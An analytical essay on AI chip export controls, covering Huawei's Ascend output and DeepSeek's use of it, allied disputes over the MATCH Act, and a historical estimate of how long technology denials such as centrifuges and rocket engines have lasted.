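Huawei's Ascend processors have reached priority users. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output of the chip. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reported that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. An earlier SemiAnalysis report found that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware.

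Answering users' requests is easier to move to new chips than training, because a company can split requests among many separate groups of processors, while training requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. There has been some progress in training on Huawei's chips since then. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of the V4-Flash version, Baptista reported for Reuters. A Huawei-led team later did the final stage of training on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But in September the leading Chinese laboratories were still training mostly on Nvidia's processors.

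Software is part of the reason. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and in DeepSeek's tests the 910C answered requests at only about 60 per cent of an H100's speed, although on paper it can do about 76 per cent as much arithmetic. DeepSeek is helping to close this gap with tools, published at the end of September, that let programmers use the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Once a company has moved its code, it will need less work to use its next order of Ascend chips.

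Other customers are short of chips. The 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huxiu, citing Reuters, put the asking price of a 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. The 950DT offers as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 at the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, but about 40 per cent less at $35,000.

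### One data centre, counted from above

Satellite photographs provide a check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to estimate how much computing equipment a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could hold, based on the number of cooling units on its roofs and how much heat they could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them were running. The study then uses estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside.

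One Chinese data centre is estimated to hold about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, with combined computing power equal to 81,000 H100s and a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the computing power of the first site.

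The comparison covers single sites, and Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips at home and rent more abroad, so China as a whole is not limited to 7 per cent of American computing power. Horinger is still large enough to train large AI models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s.

### Rapid catch-up or continuing dependence

Those who think China is catching up quickly point to Huawei's progress. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, though he gave no figures. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that the effective gap is narrowing because Huawei links many weaker chips into one system. Its current system joins 384 processors, against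 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and its next is due to join 8,192. Systems of this size use more power, and they work well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well they perform.

The argument that China will keep depending on foreign chips starts from Nvidia's present output. Huawei leads at home partly because Nvidia can sell so little there. In the quarter to July 2026, shipments of the H200 to China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's next processors should also widen its lead per chip, to about 17 times by 2027 on Epoch AI's figures. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 is 4 per cent of Nvidia's,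 since a hundredfold rise would bring it to four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The Council's claim is plausible only for processors with Chinese HBM, where Epoch AI puts the gap at nearly 200 times.

Both sides also benefit if others accept their interpretation. Nvidia warns investors that its exclusion from China is helping competitors win customers and programmers there. This is probably true, and it is also Nvidia's best argument for more export licences.

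The two readings mostly agree on the facts but compare different things. The controls are still working if the United States wants to keep a large lead in total computing power, because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. If the goal is to keep China from running capable models at all, or from using them in its armed forces, the number of chips China already makes matters more than how far it trails Nvidia, because priority users may need only a small part of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year.

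### Sales abroad

Chinese officials want Huawei to sell AI systems abroad. Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times, and in June its head of cloud services in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Limited supply has held back Huawei's global rollout of AI chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the change of plan in September. In remarks published in October, Xu confirmed that Huawei was far from meeting demand in China and had no plans for a full overseas expansion for now. He urged Huawei's suppliers to work faster and make more. These reports concern plans and give no figures for completed foreign sales.

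China could still become a rival supplier before it has enough chips for itself. Supplying a foreign government's data centre with 10,000 Ascend processors would take less than 1 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and the Chinese leadership might think the influence was worth giving up those chips. The first foreign customers would probably be governments that cannot get American licences or that want an alternative supplier to strengthen their bargaining position, as India did when it bought its reactors. They would have to accept slower chips and less mature software.

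Huawei could also keep the chips and rent out computing time through its cloud business. It would then need fewer chips to serve several countries, and China would be able to cut off foreign customers, as Washington can through American cloud companies.

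## Whether the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan will keep their controls together

Huawei can fill only part of China's demand for AI processors, so Chinese buyers still face shortages when Nvidia or TSMC refuses to supply them. These shortages will last only as long as other producers refuse too. SMIC makes Huawei's chips with Dutch lithography machines, and Chinese factories buy much of their other equipment from Japan. The four governments have no committee like COCOM and no common control list for the newest technology. Each decides on its own licences, and the United States tries to get the others to match its controls by persuading them or by applying American law to their firms.

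### What each government controls

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study, finds that, as of early 2025, allied governments can legally control chip technology but have fewer ways of doing so than the United States. The Commerce Department can restrict a type of product, a named buyer, a use, the services of American engineers, or a foreign product made with American technology. The allies rely mostly on lists of controlled products.

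| Government | Main controls on chip technology | Legal basis | What its firms earn in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI processors, memory, chipmaking machines, named buyers, services, some foreign-made goods | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | About 30% of Applied Materials' revenue in 2025 |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and the more advanced DUV machines | EU dual-use regulation, including Article 9, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security | About 20% of ASML's expected revenue in 2026 |
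| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking machine, since July 2023 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2025 |
| Taiwan | Listed high-technology goods, and named buyers including Huawei and SMIC | Foreign Trade Act | About 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 |

Dutch and Japanese export controls leave gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, though Americans could not. Neither government had a list of restricted Chinese chip companies or a specific control on helping China build its own chipmaking machines. American officials presume that they will refuse licences for China, whereas Japan reportedly decided not to adopt that presumption.

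Delay also mattered. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect only in July and the Dutch rules in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Export controls that don't cover foreign production can also fail because exporters move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Some Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply.

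### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan worries more directly than the Netherlands about Chinese military power, because Japan and China dispute islands in the East China Sea. Its share of the harm, s, is therefore larger in the refusal model. But Japan's largest toolmaker depends more on Chinese customers than ASML does, and Japanese manufacturers need Chinese minerals. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately warned Japanese officials that China might cut off those minerals if Japan tightened its chip controls. In January 2026, during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. Japan therefore has good reason to match its partners' controls but little reason to adopt them first.

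Taiwan has the most to lose from a stronger Chinese military. In June 2025 its trade authorities added Huawei and SMIC to their list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese firms need a licence to sell them listed goods. The listing followed the discovery that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through Sophgo. American law already kept TSMC from making advanced chips for either company, so the listing matters more for the smaller Taiwanese firms that sell materials and equipment or help build factories. Taiwan has also made it a national security crime to pass its most advanced chip processes to a foreign power.

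South Korea's part in the controls rests mainly on American law, which since December 2024 has required a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China, even from a Korean factory. CSIS notes that South Korea might earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. The United States also has leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix because their large memory factories in China need American tools. In August 2025 it withdrew the companies' open-ended permission to import those tools, and later replaced it with annual licences. The companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best memory technology from China, where CXMT is trying to catch up.

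### The MATCH Act

Until now the United States has usually tightened its own rules first and then given the Dutch and Japanese governments time to follow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that many in Congress now think the allies have had enough time. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version of the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026.

That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out the following steps:

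- Within 60 days of enactment, American officials list the machines and Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
- They ask allied governments to ban sales of those machines to China, and to ban both sales to the listed factories and repairs there.
- After 150 days they certify to Congress that every ally that makes such machines has done this, or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
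- The United States then applies its own ban to exports and repairs from the countries it has named.

If an ally adopts the controls later, American officials may lift theirs. If the ally then weakens its controls, the officials have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. The act would expire after five years.

Under its foreign-availability test, the bill covers machines that China does not make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. But the bill also covers every immersion DUV machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, so the bill would keep controls on the Dutch and Japanese versions even if the Chinese ones became good enough to replace them.

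The MATCH Act would extend American jurisdiction to almost any chipmaking machine, because it covers foreign equipment that contains a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The December 2024 rules had a similar provision but exempted Dutch and Japanese machines. Under the bill, the Netherlands and Japan would keep their exemption only by adopting the American policy. Factories in China that foreign companies already own could still buy machines, which would protect the Korean memory makers.

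The office of Senator Ricketts, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, argued (2026) that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last" because American rules are stricter than those of the allies. FDD Action makes a more strategic case, predicting that ending repairs could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. It says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines, which they use for multiple patterning and which need constant maintenance by the companies that built them.

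That forecast probably overstates the speed. Chinese engineers have had years of practice on these machines and can take parts from spare ones. But restricting repairs is a better control than restricting new sales, because China has already stockpiled equipment but can still be denied the help of ASML's engineers.

### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales, in June 2026 and objected more publicly in November. It told POLITICO that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *ASML caught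 between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at stake at up to $9 billion.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, and several ministers raised the bill with the American trade representative. Germany has its own interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". These details come from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting.

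Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. American supporters of the bill say that the allies have left a large gap. Both can be right, since Dutch officials may be stopping every unlicensed shipment while ASML lawfully sells older machines that American officials would like to block.

Chinese state media have eagerly covered Dutch objections to the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objections in Beijing on 25 November, and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" a week later. The Dutch parliament also wrote to the US Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging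 US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). European countermeasures have a weak record of protecting individual firms. An EU law has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions since 1996, but many large companies still left Iran in 2018 because they feared losing the American market more than they feared European courts.

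Despite the objections, the bill was still in the annual defence act on 5 December, though negotiators had softened one part. The House version would have required officials to refuse permission for repairs at the listed factories. Faisal reports that the new text would instead require ASML and other companies to get American permission to service restricted machines, and that it keeps the 150-day period. If the president signs the act in the second half of December, the allies' deadline will fall in May 2027, or in August with the full extension.

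The change gives the Dutch government less than it wanted, since the US government would still decide. But it allows approvals, so the administration could adjust the rule for an ally, or for China in a trade negotiation.

### Pax Silica

In June 2026, while lobbying against the MATCH Act, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration at the start. Members promise to work together on investment and joint ventures, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access or control by countries of concern".

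The declaration is a political undertaking. It contains no control list and does not require members to refuse any particular sale or to consult before approving one, so it requires less than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. A Dutch minister can sign it and still oppose the MATCH Act, because the Netherlands accepts the aim of keeping its best technology from China's armed forces but disputes who should decide which machines that covers.

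Allies hesitate to restrict chip technology partly because China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Pax Silica could reduce that risk if it finances mines and processing plants outside China, and this may be its main contribution. New processing plants take years to build, however, while China can delay export licences immediately.

### China as a controller

China has adopted legal powers similar to those of the United States. CSIS counts at least five Chinese economic security laws since 2020, including an export control law that covers foreign-made goods and named buyers. China also has a chokepoint in rare earth processing.

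On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets made with them, to any country. Approvals were slow, and by late May a shortage of magnets had forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. The United States responded by restricting exports of jet-engine parts and chip-design software. The two governments reached a truce in London in June, and China promised to approve more magnet sales. The United States lifted the limits on design software in early July and agreed to license Nvidia's H20 later that month. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had put the H20 into "the trade deal with the magnets".

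On 9 October 2025, China announced that foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent by value of certain Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence, and that officials would examine sales for use in advanced chips case by case. This was China's version of the US foreign direct product rule, and it could have covered machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron. It came ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

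That autumn the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology out of Europe. China stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. So a country can lose this kind of dispute over cheap, simple chips that nobody thought worth controlling.

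China is now moving to control exports of goods in which it is a leading producer. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, and technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The controls would give Beijing a say over which foreign customers Chinese companies can supply, and might slow sales of complete Chinese AI systems abroad.

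### Does American pressure hold the group together?

The refusal model can include American pressure as a penalty, F, that a supplier pays if it sells. Refusing then makes sense when

p × s × D + F > P

In the earlier example, once p had fallen to 0.2, a government with s = 0.4 averted a harm of 8 by refusing to sell and gave up a profit of 10. A penalty of 5 for selling makes refusing the better choice again (13 against 10), even if the government's opinion of the buyer has not changed.

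There are two good precedents for compliance with American controls. TSMC obeyed the American rule of 2020 and stopped supplying Huawei. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML immersion machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch government put the same machines under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch regained the licensing decision by adopting the control, and they could do the same under the MATCH Act. ASML is also less able to resist than the firms that defied the American pipeline order of 1982, because its EUV light sources come from San Diego.

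The case against pressure depends on how F changes over time. A company under threat of losing American parts has a reason to replace them, as the makers of "ITAR-free" satellites tried to do. ASML could not soon replace the American parts in its EUV machines, but a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, already makes light sources for DUV machines. Under the bill, the United States would still claim jurisdiction over a machine with no American light source, because of the chips inside it, but would have less to withhold.

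American law also cannot replace allied cooperation in enforcement. The Dutch government knows what ASML ships, and its customs officers and intelligence service are best placed to notice a false customer or an unauthorised repair. They may share less information if they see the rules as imposed from abroad. This effect is hard to measure, and neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents have tried to estimate it.

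The United States further weakened its case for allied controls by approving H20 and H200 sales to China. A Dutch minister can fairly ask why ASML should give up billions of dollars to slow Chinese chipmaking while the US government takes a share of the revenue from selling finished chips to China. Reagan's decision to sell grain to the Soviet Union drew the same complaint.

American pressure is likely to hold the four governments together for the next few years, because ASML and Tokyo Electron cannot yet replace American technology and Taiwan needs American protection. The current dispute is also narrower than the rhetoric suggests, since it concerns immersion DUV machines and repairs and not the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China. The risk of a split is greater the next time the United States asks for new controls. Governments that adopted controls under threat will have little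 reason to extend them voluntarily to whatever technology comes after EUV, and by then China may be selling some of the older machines itself.

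## How long earlier technology denials lasted, and what that implies for AI chips

The four governments will probably keep their chip controls together for the next few years. How much the controls achieve depends on how soon China can make the denied goods itself, and earlier denials give some idea of the timing. No established dataset of how long technology denials have lasted seems to exist. The closest published counts cover nuclear programmes, and they record how long states took to build something but not when other states first refused to sell it.

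### Centrifuges in twenty countries

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms that fuel a bomb. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity machines from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied, and American officials had the occupation authorities refuse the sale. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, writes that the machines would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb, but the State Department thought the sale "contrary to U.S. interests".

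By 1960 better centrifuge designs had made the technology more worrying. A study by Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could be making bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges in about five years. Israel or Brazil would need six and a half years, and Egypt or Cuba eight, with outside help. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their research. Nobody involved thought this would solve the problem, and British experts pointed out that enough was already public for others to build inefficient machines. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought it "worth trying" anyway.

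In 1964 Union Carbide revised its estimate to eight years for industrial countries, or five for those with some knowledge of American work, according to the National Security Archive. On that estimate, secrecy would delay a country by about three years.

Half a century later, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, along with once-secret British and American studies. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge design without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

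Summaries of Kemp's count differ slightly. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". States that worked alone were often quick. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that simple home-grown designs took an average of two years, against six for the more complicated one that Pakistan developed from stolen plans. Kemp's two years is the time to a working design, whereas Union Carbide estimated the time to a plant that could supply a bomb, so his figure does not prove the earlier estimates wrong.

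Kemp's sample includes only countries that had a centrifuge programme. It leaves out states that considered the difficulties and never started one, so his count does not give the odds for an average state. He also accepts that controls still help against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

He argues that the barrier fell because the technology stood still while countries' industrial skills grew. Making a centrifuge took state-of-the-art tools in the 1950s, but by the 1980s many ordinary engineering firms had good enough ones. A 1960s centrifuge will always be good enough to make bomb fuel, because the amount of uranium a bomb needs does not grow each year. Chips are different because an AI company has to compete with others that use the newest processors, so a Chinese copy of a 2022 chip loses value as Nvidia improves its own.

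### Why so few capable states built bombs

Many states can build centrifuges, but only nine have nuclear weapons. Montgomery argues that acquiring a technology is only one stage, and that many states lacked a clear reason to go further. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored a weapons programme and stopped. Jenkins adds that only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a bomb, by choice or persuasion.

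Kemp agrees that most states able to build nuclear weapons did not. He thinks they valued their ties with the United States and other countries more than a weapon, particularly when nobody was threatening them. He therefore favors influencing governments' motives over restricting technology. His critics could reply that export controls worked by making the bomb slow and expensive enough for half-hearted governments to lose interest. The historical record cannot settle this, because governments rarely say how much each reason counted.

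Either way, this source of restraint is missing for AI chips. Sweden could give up the bomb without losing much. Chinese companies want advanced processors for ordinary business, the government has made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal, and no treaty requires China to do without them. A count of bombs would therefore likely overstate how long denial will last for chips, and Kemp's count of centrifuges is the better comparison.

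Determined states don't always succeed, however. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seventeen projects in which a government had firmly committed itself to building a bomb (*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, 2013). All seven that began before about 1970 succeeded, in an average of seven years. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, and those took about seventeen years each. The early projects had seven successes in about 49 years of work, or 14 per cent a year. The later rate was below 6 per cent, because the three successes alone took about 51 years and the other seven projects added more years without a result.

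Hymans does not attribute most of the slowdown to export controls or the NPT, because inspections and controls were weak until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown began. He blames poor management, because political leaders in many of the later countries interfered in technical decisions and preferred loyal staff to competent ones. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Kemp similarly thinks the remaining hard part is running a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that could not do it.

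China is Hymans's main example of a poor country that succeeded in building a nuclear bomb. It tested one nine years after starting, three years ahead of its target, because General Nie Rongzhen protected his engineers from political interference. Hymans thinks the project would probably have failed if it had not been finished before the Cultural Revolution began two years later. China's chip industry today has far more money and trained people, and its leading firms compete with one another. Bad management could still slow the industry down, but counting on that would be unwise.

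### India's reactors, rockets and supercomputers

India has been denied more technologies than almost any other country outside a hostile bloc. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a 2026 paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Arindam Goswami uses India's experience to argue that denial makes a capable country more self-reliant.

Canada stopped helping with India's power reactors after India's 1974 nuclear test. Indian engineers finished the work themselves, and the first reactor that India built on its own, at Kalpakkam near Madras, started up in 1983. India also learned to make heavy water and fuel. Goswami stresses that this was expensive and took decades, and says that the exception the Nuclear Suppliers Group made for India in 2008 "basically admitted defeat". But India still needed foreign suppliers. It lobbied hard for the exception, partly because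 its reactors were short of uranium.

The denial of rocket engines lasted longer. India wanted a cryogenic engine to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other propellants. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines and the technology to make them from Russia. The United States imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency and the Russian seller in 1992, and the next year Russia agreed to supply only finished engines. India's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and worked in January 2014. Meanwhile, India used the Russian engines to keep launching its new rocket while it developed its own. Chinese chipmakers have been in a similar position, since they still use foreign machines bought before the controls tightened.

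The United States restricted India's access to supercomputers before the sanctions that followed India's 1998 nuclear tests, from which Goswami dates the ban. In the late 1980s it refused to sell India the powerful Cray model it wanted and offered a smaller one for weather forecasting. India set up a computing centre, which in 1991 produced the PARAM 8000 by linking many small processors that it could buy abroad. Huawei now links many weaker chips because it, too, is denied more powerful ones.

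India got its first machine quickly, but producing supercomputers at scale has been much harder. Goswami reports that by 2026 India had installed 37 of them, with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops. Roughly half their content was made in India, and the best ranked 75th in the world. He concedes that India has a long way to go, and its case gives little support to his wider claim that denying a country technology ends up strengthening it.

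### Fifteen denials compared

The table below measures each denial from the first formal refusal to the first time the buyer put its own version to real use, and separately to production at scale, meaning enough output to meet most of the buyer's ordinary needs. A case had to meet four conditions to be included:

- A government or group of governments refused a particular item to a particular buyer, by law, agreement or a recorded decision.
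- The buyer wanted the item, then or later, and tried to get or make it.
- The buyer could not yet make a comparable item when the denial began.
- Both the refusal and the outcome can be dated to within about two years.

These rules leave out Western controls on Soviet electronics, because those controls covered a whole industry and estimates of the American lead conflict. They leave out American controls on satellites and encryption, because those applied to customers almost everywhere. They also leave out Brazil's centrifuges, because the United States lost its power to refuse them when the occupation of West Germany ended in 1955. Most of the dates are those commonly given in histories of each technology, and a few could be off by a year or two.

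| Item | Buyer | First formal denial | First domestic use (years later) | Production at scale (years later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machines | United States | 1774 | 1790 (16) | About 1815 (41) |
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union | 1946 | 1949 (3) | About 1951 (5) |
| Gas centrifuges | Pakistan | 1960 | 1978 (18) | About 1985 (25) |
| Wide steel pipe | Soviet Union | 1962 | 1963 (1) | Not before the ban ended in 1966 (4) |
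| Power reactors | India | 1974 | 1983 (9) | About 2000 (26) |
| Reprocessing plant | South Korea | 1976 | Gave up by 1981 (5) | Gave up (5) |
| Supercomputers | India | 1987 | 1991 (4) | Not before sanctions ended in 2001 (14) |
| Condor II missile | Argentina | 1987 | Gave up in 1991 (4) | Gave up (4) |
| Modern fighter engines | China | 1989 | About 2010 (21) | About 2020 (31) |
| Cryogenic rocket engine | India | 1992 | 2014 (22) | About 2017 (25) |
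| EUV machines | China | 2019 | **Still holding** (7) | **Still holding** (7) |
| Advanced phone processors | Huawei | 2020 | 2023 (3) | By 2026 (6) |
| AI processors | China | 2022 | 2023 (1) | **Still holding** (4) |
| Immersion DUV machines | China | 2023 | **Still holding**, on trial (3) | **Still holding** (3) |
| High-bandwidth memory | China | 2024 | 2026 (2) | **Still holding** (2) |

Eleven of the fifteen denials ended with the buyer using its own version. This took four years or less in six cases and between nine and 22 years in the other five. Only seven buyers have reached production at scale, and the median time they took was 25 years.

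The technology denials that lasted a long time include those for two kinds of engine. An engineer can take apart a foreign jet engine and measure every part without learning how to cast turbine blades that survive the engine's heat. EUV machines seem closer to these engines than to steel pipe, which a country could get by expanding an existing industry, or supercomputers, which it could build from parts it could buy. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, note that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

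Two of the recent Chinese successes depended on foreign goods. SMIC made Huawei's phone and AI processors on machines that ASML had been allowed to sell, and the AI processors of 2023 used foreign memory. Lind and Mastanduno nonetheless think Huawei emerged from its cut-off "arguably stronger", since it also developed an operating system to replace Google's. That is a fair description for phones, but Huawei still cannot meet demand for its AI processors.

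### From the table to a yearly rate

Statisticians who study how long machines or patients last often begin with a simple measure that also makes use of cases that have not ended. They count the endings and divide by the total time under observation. A denial in force for one year adds one case-year, whether or not it later ends. The yearly rate is

h = endings ÷ case-years

If the rate stays constant, the chance that a denial still in force will last another t years is

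e^(−h × t)

If 8 denials ended in 120 case-years, the annual rate of ending, h, would be 0.067, and the chance of a denial lasting five more years would be e^(−0.067 × 5), or 72 per cent.

A denial can also end because an ally starts selling. If the chance of that is 10 per cent a year and unrelated to the buyer's progress, the combined rate at which the denial could end is 0.167 a year, and its chance of lasting five more years falls to 43 per cent. The buyer's progress and the allies' discipline then matter about equally, though governments can do more about the allies' discipline.

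The real table has 11 endings in 119 case-years if a denial ends at first domestic use, and 7 endings in 202 case-years if it ends only at production at scale. Denials that still hold and the two cases in which the buyer gave up add years but no endings.

| What counts as an ending | Endings | Case-years | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting five more years | With a further 10% a year for allied defection |
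|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 8 | 120 | 6.7% | 72% | 43% |
| First domestic use | 11 | 119 | 9.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Production at scale | 7 | 202 | 3.5% | 84% | 51% |

For AI chips, production at scale is usually a better measure than a first processor of how long a denial lasted. A first processor matters to a laboratory or an army with urgent needs, but the American lead in total computing power shrinks only when Chinese factories produce in volume.

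### How likely is an ally to defect?

COCOM's record gives a rough check on the 10 per cent figure. Members openly broke ranks or broke the rules in at least five well-known episodes over 45 years, or about 11 per cent a year: Britain's break with the China list in 1957, the pipe sales of the early 1960s, the French milling machines of the 1970s, the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales of the early 1980s, and the pipeline dispute of 1982. But each episode concerned one class of goods, and COCOM controlled more than a hundred, so the chance that allies would break ranks over any particular item was much lower than 10 per cent.

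The chip controls cover fewer goods than earlier denials did, and those goods have far fewer sellers. Only the Dutch government has to refuse export licences for EUV machines, and it has granted no new one for China since 2019. Seven years without a defection make a rate much above 10 per cent a year unlikely, but they do not rule out 10 per cent, which would still give about a 50 per cent chance of seeing none in that time.

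The rate of defection also depends on the response to earlier defections. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) argues that the French sales of milling machines drew hardly any punishment, which left other COCOM members wondering why they should keep complying. Toshiba Machine's decision to sell supports this. The two events were therefore connected, and a constant rate doesn't account for the higher chance that another ally will sell after one has sold.

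The United States imposed the controls on AI chips and was also the first government to loosen them. It began restricting the chips in October 2022 and agreed to license Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, less than three years later. An estimate of how long the controls will last that counts only defections by allies would leave out a change in US policy, which is the most likely way for them to end.

### Weak points in the calculation

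People write histories of denials that failed dramatically, such as the attempt to keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. A denial that discouraged a buyer from trying at all leaves little trace, and the rules above exclude it. The rate is therefore probably too high for denials in general, though this bias matters less for China, which is certainly trying.

Two borderline decisions about which cases and years to count each change the estimate by three or four percentage points. Including Brazil, whose own centrifuges first enriched uranium in 1982, adds one ending and 28 case-years, and raises the chance that a denial lasts five more years from 63 to 66 per cent. Counting Pakistan from 1975, when Khan brought home the designs, instead of from 1960 removes 15 case-years and lowers the chance from 63 to 59 per cent.

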